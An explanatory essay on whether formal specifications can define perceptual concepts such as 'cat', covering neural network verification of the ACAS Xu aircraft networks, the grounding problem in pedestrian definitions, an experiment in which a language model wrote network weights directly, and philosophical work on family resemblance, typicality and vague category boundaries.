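# Can formal specification capture perceptual concepts such as what a cat looks like?

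## What is a formal specification, and what would one for "cat" have to say?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system does what its designers intend. Chip designers use it routinely, software engineers use it to find bugs, and over roughly the past decade researchers have extended it to neural networks, the trained programs behind most current image recognition. Each proof requires a *formal specification*, a statement in mathematical logic of what the system must do, precise enough for a program to check. People can write one for sorting a list or for parts of aircraft collision avoidance, but nobody has written one that defines whether a photograph shows a cat in terms of the numbers that make up the photograph.

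Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure. A program called a *verifier* takes a description of the system, a model of the environment in which the system will run, and the specification. It returns either a proof that the system meets the specification in that environment or a *counterexample*, a concrete case in which the system fails. Where the system is a single network that turns an input into an output, the environment model shrinks to a condition on the inputs, and the claim fits on one line:

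for every x, if P(x) then Q(x, f(x)).

Here f is the *network under verification*, x is its input and f(x) is its output. The *precondition* P specifies which inputs the claim covers, and the *postcondition* Q specifies what the output must satisfy. A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, so proving the claim means showing that no such input exists.

A proof has to cover every input that P allows, while a test checks f only on chosen inputs. Since P may allow infinitely many inputs, the verifier cannot run the network on each, so it works on whole regions of them. Suppose one unit of a network computes 2a − b and replaces any negative result with zero. If a and b each lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 2. A verifier can carry bounds like these from layer to layer until it reaches the network's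 output. If the final bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again on each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in this year's contest worked this way.

### Two tasks that people can specify

Sorting is one of the easiest tasks to specify. The precondition is that the input x is a list of n numbers. The postcondition is that the output y satisfies y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ and that every number occurs in y exactly as often as in x. These conditions determine the correct output for every input, so they form a *complete specification*. Without the requirement about how often each number occurs, they would form a *partial specification*. Every correct sorting program would meet it, but so would a program that always returns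 a list of n zeros. Neither specification depends on how the program works internally. Researchers have trained neural networks to sort, and Seshia and colleagues note that the ordinary specifications of program verification apply to such networks too.

The aircraft case is closer to real engineering. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a new verifier on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes and were exploring replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", weak left, weak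 right, strong left and strong right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

One of the ten properties that they checked runs, in English: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". The formal precondition is a list of intervals:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the intruder lies within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, about 3.4 degrees to either side;
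- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, where π (about 3.14) would be exactly opposite;
- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

The postcondition is that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest of the five. "Directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles because each input already measures something that a pilot would name. Somebody had to choose 0.06, and another engineer might have chosen 0.1, but anyone can see the choice and dispute it.

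Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because a continuous network can misbehave between the tested points. Their verifier proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in about eight hours of computing. They caution that the program used rounded arithmetic, with safeguards that increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them. Checking has since become much faster. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems under a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and refuting 47, according to Ladner and colleagues.

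The failures in the 2017 study revealed faults in both the networks and the specification. For one property, about an intruder with a large vertical separation, the verifier found an encounter in which the network departed from the lookup table. The network was at fault, and the plan was to retrain it. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the investigators decided that the mistake was in the property and the behaviour was acceptable, since the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A specification can be exact and still require something that nobody needs. People could discover this here because each counterexample described an encounter in feet and radians.

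The ten properties are a partial specification, because a network could satisfy all of them and still give poor advice in encounters that none of them covers.

### The phrase that has no formula

An image classifier has the same mathematical form. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The classifier turns that list into one score per label, and the label with the highest score is its answer. The set of all possible such lists is called *pixel space*. If each value can take 256 levels, pixel space contains 256 to the power of 150,528 images, a number more than 362,000 digits long, and nearly all of those images look like television static.

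The natural specification is

for every image x of a cat, f(x) = cat.

The postcondition, that the score for "cat" exceeds every other score, is no harder to write than the one for the aircraft. But the precondition is still an English phrase. Before a verifier can use the specification, someone must replace "image of a cat" with a function that takes 150,528 numbers and returns true or false, and the proof's value depends entirely on that function.

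A specification that requires the network f to label every cat image as a cat must define "cat image". Defining it as "one of these 10,000 labelled photographs" is precise, but proving the claim then amounts to testing the network on each photograph. The definition could also include every image that differs only slightly from one of the photographs. This gives a property called local robustness, which verifiers routinely check, but it doesn't cover cats that look unlike those in the collection. If a cat image is "an image that f labels as a cat", every network meets the specification, including useless ones. "An image that most people would call a cat" is close to the intended meaning, but no verifier can evaluate it.

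If the replacement formula leaves out cats seen from behind, the proof can still succeed, but it won't cover them. If the formula includes foxes, the verifier returns pictures of foxes as counterexamples even though the network classified them correctly. Even with a perfect formula, the specification is only partial, because a network that answers "cat" to everything satisfies it. A complete specification would also require that f answer "cat" for no other image, so the formula would have to include every cat and exclude everything else.

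The intervals that worked well for ACAS Xu do not help specify "cat". Seshia and colleagues distinguish pixel space from a space of *semantic features*, which are properties of a scene that people name, such as which cars and pedestrians are present. "Has whiskers" is also a semantic feature. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network are semantic features, but no single number in a photograph is one. The red value at row 112, column 90 may belong to an ear in one picture and to a sofa in the next, and a small turn of the camera moves the ear to other coordinates. Restricting that value to an interval therefore does not separate cats from sofas. Writing "has whiskers and pointed ears" as the precondition does not help either, because we have no formula for whiskers or pointed ears.

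### What current specification languages can express

The difficulty may lie in the languages people use to write these formulas, which have been crude. The standard one, VNN-LIB, originally offered comparisons on the numbered inputs and outputs of a single network. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) complain that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics filled a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

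Its successor, defined in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), can express considerably more. A query can combine comparisons with "and" and "or", use addition, subtraction and multiplication, and refer to values inside a network as well as its inputs and outputs. It can also involve several networks, or several copies of one. This allows it to express monotonicity (raising an input never lowers the output), robustness across all inputs at once, and the claim that a network behaves much as it did before retraining. The writer states the negation of the desired property, and the verifier searches for values that satisfy it. If none exist, the property holds.

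The 2026 competition shows the kinds of problems people pose in practice. It had 3,618 of them in 30 groups. Besides the aircraft rules, Ladner and colleagues list limits on power flow in electricity grids, the stability of a controller for a small drone, and monotonicity in a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last. For ordinary photographs, the property usually concerns small changes to a given picture. The largest image classifier in the set, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters and the 150,528 inputs discussed above, and its properties range from altering one pixel to altering all of them. A few groups describe images using camera movement or an image generator. None of the descriptions defines, in pixels, the thing to be recognised.

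Newer languages do not supply one either. An example in Roy and colleagues declares an input called "image", but the verifier treats it as an array of 1 × 3 × 224 × 224 numbers, and the name is only a label. Cordeiro and colleagues reproduce a handwritten-digit example written in Vehicle, a higher-level language with reusable definitions. It defines a "valid image" as one in which every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, a condition that static also meets.

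Still, the main obstacle is probably the lack of a formula for cats that people have grounds to accept as the meaning of the word, rather than the grammar of the specification language. VNN-LIB lacked the sines and cosines needed for the electricity-grid problems, so the designers of those problems built the functions into the network to be checked. Version 2.0 allows two networks in one query, so it could already express "whenever network g answers cat, so does network f". Someone who had a formula for cats in the form of a network g could give it to a verifier today, though the verifier might not finish.

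### Three questions inside one

For a perceptual task that mimics human perception, Seshia and colleagues say, a formal specification is "very hard, if not impossible" to write. That judgement is widely shared, but it runs together questions that can have different answers:

- Does any formula pick out the images of cats?
- Can a person write it?
- Can anyone confirm that it matches the human concept?

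For sorting, the answer to all of these questions is yes, so the distinction rarely comes up in ordinary program verification. For cats, the answers can differ. Whether a formula exists is a matter of logic. Pixel space is finite, so a long enough list of images would serve once it was settled which images belong on it, but knowing that such a list is possible doesn't give anyone the list. A formula can also exist without a person having written it. A trained network is a very long formula made of additions, multiplications and cut-offs, and training fills in its numbers.

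The difficulty is then confirming that the formula describes cats. A reader can check the definition of sorting by reading two lines, and the aircraft properties by reading a few intervals, but nobody could tell by reading a formula over 150,528 pixel values whether it describes cats. People can look at the images it accepts instead, and they are very good at judging those. If they see a fox that the formula counts as a cat, they know the formula is wrong. But however many images they check, they can't confirm that it is right, because the proof is meant to cover the images nobody has looked at.

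## Why has nobody written the definition by hand?

People have tried to write such a definition, at least for pedestrians. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines how carmakers could apply ISO 26262, the automotive safety standard for electronics and software, to components that learn from examples. The standard assumes that engineers specify each component completely and then check it against the specification. Engineers have no complete specification for recognizing pedestrians, which by the study's weighted count rules out half of the standard's verification methods and nearly half of its testing methods, even when engineers can understand how the component works.

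Safety engineers know what the requirement *detect a pedestrian in the road* leaves out. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) calls it too superficial. Someone would have to settle which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance the system must detect one, and how much of the person may be hidden. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which argues that a particular emergency braking system is safe, works around the definition. It requires the pedestrian recogniser to reject input that does not resemble its training data, so that the car does not brake when no pedestrian is there.

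### A formula for pedestrians

Salay and Czarnecki start with a description in English: an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and standing. They then translate it into first-order logic, which combines statements using "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there exists". With the notation slightly changed, an image I satisfies the formula if it shows an object and there exist parts l₁, l₂, t, a₁, a₂ and h in I such that

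Leg(l₁) ∧ Leg(l₂) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a₁) ∧ Arm(a₂) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l₁, l₂, t, a₁, a₂) ∧ l₁ ≠ l₂ ∧ a₁ ≠ a₂.

The sign ∧ means "and", and the last two conditions stop one leg or arm from counting twice. The formula is looser than the English because it omits the standing posture and leaves the head out of the list of connected parts. A head lying beside a headless body would therefore satisfy the formula. Anyone who knows what the words mean can find and fix both omissions in a minute, which is an advantage of writing definitions this way.

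Salay and Czarnecki offer the formula only as a *sufficient condition*, meaning that whatever satisfies it is a pedestrian. Many pedestrians do not satisfy it. Their example is a person in a wheelchair who is missing an arm and whose head is behind another object. They also give a *necessary condition*, which is that every pedestrian must be less than 8 feet tall, though many things under that height are not pedestrians.

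A detector could satisfy these two conditions by finding every standing person with all limbs visible and rejecting everything over 8 feet, and still ignore every wheelchair user. One could add clauses for wheelchairs, crutches, prams, umbrellas and people bending down to tie a shoe, but nobody knows how to tell when the list is complete.

Both conditions are also said to hold only "with high likelihood". A shop-window mannequin has a torso, a head and the right number of limbs, and a person on stilts may be taller than 8 feet. An engineer can tolerate such exceptions, but a proof about every input can't have any. If the specification requires the answer "pedestrian" for everything that fits the formula, a detector that correctly ignores mannequins violates it.

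### The words inside the formula

A verifier could not evaluate even a finished list of clauses, because the formula defines "pedestrian" using "leg", "torso", "arm" and "head", and none of those words has a definition in pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding problem*, and relate it to the symbol grounding problem that Stevan Harnad described in cognitive science in 1990. The necessary condition has the same problem, since a photograph doesn't record height. A child close to the camera and an adult further away can fill the same number of pixel rows.

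A parallel formula for a cat could require parts h, b, t, e₁, e₂ and w in the image such that

Head(h) ∧ Body(b) ∧ Tail(t) ∧ PointedEar(e₁) ∧ PointedEar(e₂) ∧ Whiskers(w) ∧ On(e₁, h) ∧ On(e₂, h) ∧ On(w, h) ∧ Joined(h, b) ∧ Joined(b, t) ∧ e₁ ≠ e₂.

The formula is a poor description of cats. Foxes satisfy it, but a Manx cat doesn't because it has no tail, and a cat seen from behind doesn't because its whiskers are hidden. Still, much of the formula can be translated into statements about pixels. "There exists a part" can mean "there exists a rectangle of pixels", and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 635 million rectangles, so a program could in principle try them all. "Joined" can mean that two rectangles touch, and e₁ ≠ e₂ can mean that they are different rectangles, but PointedEar can't be translated this way.

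Suppose someone defines a pointed ear as a triangle of pixels that differ in brightness from their surroundings. The gable of a house and a slice of pizza both fit this definition, but an ear seen edge-on does not. Adding "unless the head is turned away" fixes one case, but that phrase then needs its own definition.

For some images, though, people can write definitions that go all the way down to the pixels. Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, had a language model write short Python functions that each measure one feature of an image, and trained decision trees to combine them. To separate handwritten 8s from 5s, one 30-line function counts the ends of pen strokes. It defines an end completely, as an ink pixel with exactly one neighbouring ink pixel. The best version of the system classified 96.9% of handwritten digits correctly, but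 decision trees working on the raw pixels reached 95.6%, so the written features added little. The researchers regard digits as a sanity check.

The method did worse on photographs of birds, where the task was to separate land birds from water birds. The classifier correctly identified every land bird shown against land, but only 84% of those shown against water. For one misclassified land bird, two of the three most influential features measured vegetation. "Mostly green pixels" is easy to define, and in that collection it usually went with land birds. The language model had also written features for the birds' colours, but the trained trees did not use them.

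### Asking a language model to write it

A recent experiment comes close to measuring the grounding problem. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked large language models to write the internal numbers of small neural networks directly, with no training. Most of the study concerns science questions, but one test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, including cats, where guessing gets 10% right. Working from raw pixels, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote networks in eight designs that scored between 21% and 28%. Giving the model 192 labelled images from each class made little difference, though the rules barred it from analysing them with code. The same eight designs, trained normally on 45,000 labelled images, scored between 49% and 71%.

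Ok and Lee then changed the input, using DINOv2, a separate network pretrained on unlabelled photographs, to turn each patch of a picture into one of 256 codes. Claude Opus 5.5 looked at five pictures containing each code, named the object in each, and wrote a table of 2,570 numbers linking codes to classes. The table scored 96.1%. Ordinary training on the codes reached 95.8% with only 100 labelled images, so Ok and Lee credit the pretrained network for the accuracy.

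The language model could recognise the objects, since it named them well enough to fill in that table, but it could not turn what it recognised into a rule about pixels. People have much the same difficulty. A two-year-old can tell cats from dogs, as *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) observes, yet programs that do so fairly reliably had existed for only about ten years by then.

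Language models do much better when the input already has a meaning they can state. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote networks that sorted news articles into four topics, using only the topic names and a list of 2,000 common words. The networks scored about 84%, and ordinary training needed thousands of labelled articles to match that. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026), coding models wrote classification rules one at a time from labelled examples. On tables of data, the rules were competitive with those from the best specialised methods, and on text they were far better. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes a model that received 100 numbers of 100 digits each, labelled by whether they were prime. It began with simple rules about digits and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard test for primality.

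Ok and Lee tested one way of writing definitions, under tight restrictions, and a later model may do better. Still, their result is hard to explain if all that was missing was someone patient enough to write a long formula.

### The circularity argument

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that a definition in pixels would make machine learning unnecessary. They consider a car that must slow down when a stop sign comes into view. A formal version of this rule would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign in terms of pixels. If anyone could write that, they argue, a programmer could build the detector from the specification.

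*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) argues from the property instead of the program. To state that a car has detected every pedestrian in an image, one must know whether the image contains pedestrians, and where. Anyone who could determine this from the image without error would already have solved the problem the car's network is meant to solve. Both groups use the argument to motivate a substitute for the definition. Xie and colleagues use a second trained network, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues use a simulator, whose settings record where the pedestrians are.

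The stop sign is a good example because nobody disputes what one is. Traffic authorities publish drawings with exact dimensions and colours. But those drawings define a piece of painted metal, and a camera records that metal from some angle, in some light, perhaps behind a branch. So the grounding problem would remain even if "cat" were defined as precisely as "stop sign".

The argument from unnecessary learning doesn't prove that a definition is impossible. The argument is that we wouldn't need learning if we had a definition, so our need for learning shows that no definition can exist. But the developers of the aircraft networks in the previous section already had the advice in a table and wanted networks to save space. A definition of "stop sign" that took an hour to evaluate on each image would be useless in a car, and might be hard to use in verification, but it would still determine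 what counts as correct. The claim that we need learning is also based only on what programmers have managed so far. It shows that nobody has a definition that is both accurate and fast enough to use, which is weaker than showing that there can't be one.

The argument by Girard-Satabin and colleagues relies on the words "without any mistake". People recognize pedestrians in images with few mistakes, and that has not made perception software redundant. A verifier lacks a version of this ability that it can evaluate. The argument does show that such a version would be about as valuable as the detector itself, so there is little hope of getting it as an easy first step.

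Salay and Czarnecki similarly argue that before using machine learning for a safety requirement, engineers should assess whether ordinary programming could meet it acceptably, and write the program if it could. Engineers would then judge each requirement separately, which seems to fit the evidence better than a general verdict.

### A formula exists

Neither version of the argument bears on whether some formula picks out the cat images. Pixel space is finite, so the list of all cat images mentioned earlier would do. Written as a formula, it is "x is this image, or this one, or this one", which uses only "or" and equality. A neural network could also pick them out. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) shows that a three-layer network can compute any function of a string of bits if its middle layer is large enough.

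If cat images were an arbitrary selection from all possible images, no one could write down a rule for them, and no network could learn one. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ yes-or-no rules about n bits, so describing an arbitrary one takes at least 2ⁿ bits. Lin and colleagues point out that beyond n = 260, 2ⁿ exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. Eleven colour pixels, at 24 bits each, already take 264 bits.

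Perceptual concepts are evidently not arbitrary. The image classifier VGGNet-16 has 138 million parameters, which at 32 bits each come to about 4.4 billion bits, small enough to fit on a phone. Lin and colleagues attribute this compactness to physics, which produces only a minute fraction of the possible images and gives them regularities that networks are well suited to exploit.

A trained network is also a formula, as noted earlier, and one that a verifier can read. The unit from the previous section that computes 2a − b becomes

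(2a − b ≥ 0 ∧ z = 2a − b) ∨ (2a − b < 0 ∧ z = 0),

where z is the unit's output and ∨ means "or". Joining such statements for all the units gives a formula for the whole network. Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that the translation is easy because these networks contain no loops, and they built a tool that does it. Xie and colleagues describe the same step as the basis of one of the two most popular families of verifiers.

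This formula describes the images that the network accepts, mistakes included, so it doesn't prove that a short and *exact* formula for cats exists. It does show that training can produce formulas of manageable length that come close on ordinary photographs, so a flat claim that logic cannot express perceptual concepts is wrong. Nobody has yet managed to write such a formula from an understanding of cats, or to confirm that a formula obtained some other way is right.

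*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) identifies much the same difficulty in tasks that involve a version of the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether a person can tell it from a human being. The standard of correctness in such tasks is a person's judgement, and a complete formula would have to reproduce that judgement for every image.

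### Would a checker be easier to write?

A specification only has to recognise correct answers, which for many problems is much easier than producing them. Twenty different numbers can be arranged in about 2.4 billion billion orders. Finding the sorted order takes some method, but checking it takes only a single pass through the list and a count. If the same were true of cats, someone might write the checker by hand and train the recogniser.

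A complete checker for image labels provides nearly everything needed to build a recogniser. Suppose a checker C(x, y) returns true exactly when y is the right label for image x. Anyone can then recognise cats by evaluating C(x, cat), and with 1,000 possible labels, at most 1,000 evaluations find the right one. A sorting checker is much less help in working out how to sort, because using it the same way on 20 items could mean trying all 2.4 billion billion orders.

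If the network were made to mark the ears, tail and legs as well as return a label, a short program could check that the ears are on the head and the tail is at the other end. But the program would have to confirm that the regions marked as ears contain ears. Otherwise the network could mark two sofa cushions in the right positions and pass. Recognising an ear in a small region may be easier than recognising a cat in a large one, but it is the same kind of task and has the same grounding problem.

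Partial checkers are easier to find. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using the height rule while the car is driving. When the trained detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the car would treat any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. This is cautious, but they say applying the rule to every object would be unrealistic, since it would classify dogs and litter bins as pedestrians. They also list conditions that don't describe what a pedestrian looks like. For example, shifting the picture's contents one pixel to the right should not change the answer, and neither should snow. A program can check the shift condition exactly, but a detector that answers "yes" to everything would pass.

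Seshia and colleagues suggest in their 2017 essay that a "likely specification", which engineers could infer from observed behaviour, could be enough for testing a component, as opposed to proving it correct. A tester can tolerate some false alarms from such a specification, but a proof based on it would carry over every mistake in it.

### Definitions outside first-order logic

Salay and Czarnecki argue that first-order logic suits pixels badly but that a different specification language might do better. Their example is the *deformable part model*, an object detection technique that Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues developed in the late 2000s. It was a leading method until neural networks replaced it.

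Such a model describes an object as a set of parts held together by imaginary springs. Each part has a template, a small grid of numbers recording which edge directions to expect where. Each also has a preferred position relative to the whole, with a penalty that grows as the part moves away from it. For a proposed placement of the parts,

score = (how well each template matches the image at its place) − (the penalties for displaced parts),

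with both terms summed over all parts. The model reports a pedestrian if some placement scores above a threshold. This has the same shape as the first-order formula, since both ask whether there exist parts in a suitable arrangement. The difference is that a program can evaluate a template on pixels, whereas nobody knew how to evaluate Leg(l₁).

The numbers in the templates come from training on labelled pictures, as Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge: a person supplies a starting model and examples do the rest. They count it as a specification language anyway, because people can interpret the result. More generally, they ask four things of anything that is to serve as a specification:

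- it stands for a large, possibly infinite, set of instances;
- its meaning is formally defined, so that it is settled which set it stands for;
- a person who examines it can grasp the limits of that set, and so be highly confident about what the instances are like;
- a program can answer questions about it and draw inferences from it.

The two-line definition of sorting meets every criterion. A collection of labelled photographs fails the first because it covers only the photographs in it. The pedestrian formula is easy to read but has no settled meaning in pixels. A trained network has an exact meaning, and verifiers can answer at least some questions about it, but nobody can find the limits of what it accepts by examining its 138 million numbers.

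Deformable part models do better than networks on the third requirement, though perhaps not by as much as Salay and Czarnecki hope. A person can look at a template, see that it resembles a leg, and see how far it can move in the model. Seeing what else would match is harder. A pattern of two roughly vertical edges also fits a lamp post or a table leg, and no one can judge by eye whether such matches would push the total score over the threshold, because the score is summed across all the parts. Neural networks overtook these models in accuracy in the mid-2010s, and those networks usually have no component a reader could identify as the leg.

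## Does the human concept have a boundary to specify?

The attempts at definition so far all assume that words like "cat" and "pedestrian" have definite meanings, which someone only has to express in logic. Philosophers and psychologists have long doubted that ordinary words have such meanings. If people have no exact rule for what counts as a cat, a formula that classifies every image must decide cases that the word leaves open.

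### Concepts without a common feature

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common, and tells readers to look at actual games before assuming that there must be something. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any of the skill that tennis does. He finds only overlapping similarities, which he calls *family resemblances* because relatives share a build, an eye colour or a way of walking in varying combinations.

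Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, describe the pattern with letters. Suppose that a category has four members, with the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Each member shares a feature with another, but no feature belongs to all four. A definition that joins features with "and" must fail here, since any feature it required would exclude some member. A definition that uses "or" succeeds:

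(A ∧ B) ∨ (B ∧ C) ∨ (C ∧ D) ∨ (D ∧ E).

Wittgenstein considers an answer of this kind and dismisses it as playing with words. His objection is fair if the question is what the members have in common, but a verifier doesn't need them to share a common feature. Family resemblance explains why the clauses for pedestrians kept multiplying, but it doesn't show that no formula exists.

Wittgenstein's more serious point is that people can give a word like "number" rigid limits but use "game" without any: "We do not know the boundaries because none have been drawn." Anyone may draw one for a special purpose. Shawver's *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* gives the example of someone who says that, for now, "game" means something with a score and a definite winner. Wittgenstein compares this to defining a pace as 75 centimetres, which makes the measure exact, though people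 could already use paces without the definition. On this view, someone can specify "game", but they are deciding how to use the word and can't claim to have found what it already meant.

### How people sort things

Rosch and Mervis tested whether everyday categories have this structure. They gave 400 psychology students the names of ordinary things and a minute and a half to list the attributes of each. The names came from six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing), with 20 in each. Four categories had a single attribute that applied to all 20 members, and the other two had none. Some of the shared attributes were too broad to define a category, such as "you eat it", which is true of every fruit but also of bread.

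They then scored each item by counting how many items in the category had each of its attributes, so an attribute found in 15 of the 20 items added 15 points. Items with high scores tended to be those that other people had rated as good examples of the category. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order, ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

The results also suggest why people expect a definition to exist. The five most typical vehicles (cars, trucks, buses, motorcycles and trains) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical, which included skates and elevators, had only two. Someone who hears "vehicle" thinks of cars and buses, notices how much they share, and assumes the rest are similar.

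"Cat" is probably more like "chair" than like "furniture". In another experiment, Rosch and Mervis used 15 pictures each of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps. Members of these narrower categories had many more attributes in common, although people still listed plenty that only some members had. People also still rated some members as better examples than others, and the ratings again correlated with shared attributes, at between 0.69 and 0.94.

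These ratings measure how typical each picture is of its category, so they don't show that membership itself is a matter of degree. The instructions explained the task by saying that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese is less so, though both are dogs. The two judges who chose the pictures also kept only those they would clearly call a car, a chair and so on, so the experiment compared good examples with poor ones and included no borderline cases. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, discusses a clearer case. "Grandmother" has an exact definition, the mother of a parent, yet people find a white-haired woman who bakes cookies a more typical grandmother than one with neither trait.

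In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton students directly whether each of 540 things belonged to a given category, then asked them again in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends and often contradicted their own earlier answers about them. According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, the sessions were two weeks apart and people changed up to 22% of their answers on borderline items. These changes make it hard to argue that each person has a sharp boundary and that people only differ in where they put it.

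Hampton later analysed 482 of those items, in 17 categories. By his counts, about 120 received a "yes" from more than 95% of the students and 38 from fewer than 5%, which leaves 324 in between. The list mixed clear cases with intermediate ones, so these figures don't mean that people are in doubt about two-thirds of what they see.

Hampton proposes that people compare a thing with an idealised member of the category and say "yes" if the similarity passes a threshold. The deformable part model detects pedestrians in pictures in much the same way. After a correction for differences between the lists, typicality alone accounted for about 86% of the variation in how often people said "yes". But students accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than the typicality ratings predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. He suggests that people give more weight to appearance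 when they rate typicality, and more to a thing's underlying nature when they decide what it is.

These membership judgements were all about words. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) studied pictures in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They created a dataset called CIFAR-10H by collecting about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, the set of tiny photographs. People agreed on most of the images and disagreed on a minority.

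A split of this kind is weaker evidence about the concept than it may appear. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so people may divide between "cat" and "dog" because they lack information about an animal that was plainly one or the other when photographed. Sharper photographs would settle many of these disagreements. The students who disagreed about bookends knew exactly what bookends are and were unsure whether "furniture" covers them, so a better view wouldn't have helped.

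### Being a cat and looking like one

Appearance can conflict completely with underlying nature. In an earlier study that Hampton describes, people read about an animal born to two zebras. After a special experimental diet, it looked and behaved just like a horse, with a plain brown coat. Only a third said it was really a zebra. Another example was a fruit from an orange tree that looked and tasted like a lemon because of unusual growing conditions. Again, only a third thought it was really an orange.

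The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that a thing's underlying nature normally determines whether it is a cat. In a 1962 paper, "It Ain't Necessarily So", he imagined people discovering that all cats are robots controlled from Mars. He argued that people would still call them cats, and would conclude that they had been wrong about cats rather than that cats had never existed. If so, "animal" is not part of the definition of "cat" in the way that "female" is part of the definition of "grandmother".

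Followers of Saul Kripke, who developed a related theory of names, hold that cats are necessarily animals. The dissertation *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990) points out that this may only seem to contradict Putnam, provided that his "might" concerns what people could discover. The puzzle is then how cats could still turn out to be robots when people already know that they are not.

Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), states the theory behind the example. People use a word like "lemon" for whatever shares the nature of ordinary lemons, even if they don't know what that nature is. Something that looked and tasted like a lemon, but turned out under an electron microscope to be a machine, would not be a lemon in the usual sense. He allows for other senses, since someone may point to a plastic lemon and call it "the lemon". If explorers found silicon-based creatures on Mars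 that looked just like tigers, whether to call them tigers would depend on the context.

A similar point applies to Wittgenstein's comparison with families. *Family resemblances and criteria* objects to the common reading on which games form a family because they resemble one another. In real families, members resemble one another because they are related, and a son belongs to his father's family even if he looks nothing like him. The same applies to cats, since they have cats for parents.

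A camera, however, does not record parentage or chemistry. Suppose that a cat and a perfect robot replica, photographed in the same position and light, produce exactly the same image. Any formula over pixels, or any network, gives that image a single answer, so it must be wrong about either the cat or the replica. If a specification requires the answer "cat" when, and only when, a real cat was in front of the camera, no classifier of single images can satisfy it. A specification of what *looks* like a cat avoids this problem, but it also includes the replica.

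Engineers will rarely meet a perfect replica, but they will face the same choice in ordinary cases, such as a stuffed cat, a pencil drawing of a cat, or a cat hidden behind a sofa except for its tail. The stuffed cat may be a toy or a taxidermied animal with a real cat's skin. The drawing shows a cat, though nobody would mistake it for a real one. The picture of the sofa includes a real cat, but almost none of what people associate with cats is visible.

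The classifier's correct answer depends on its use. Someone who searches a photo album for "cat" would probably be glad to find the drawing but might be puzzled to get the picture of a sofa. A robot lawnmower must stop for a cat's tail sticking out of long grass, can ignore drawings, and loses little by stopping for a toy. A camera that counts strays should count the tail but not the toy. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, make the general point with tomatoes, which people group with lettuce for cooking and with oranges for biology. The instruction "specify 'cat'" is therefore incomplete until someone says what the label is for, which can't be learned by studying cats more closely.

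### Does a blurred boundary rule out a specification?

A formula divides all images into two groups with nothing in between, and the concept "cat" doesn't. No formula can therefore specify the concept if "specify" means reproducing the human concept exactly, including its vague boundary. Engineers rarely need that. "Tall" is a standard example of a vague word, and Shapiro and Roberts show how easily people can make it precise, for example by calling a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. This cut-off is arbitrary, as was the 0.06 radians in the aircraft rule, but it is usable.

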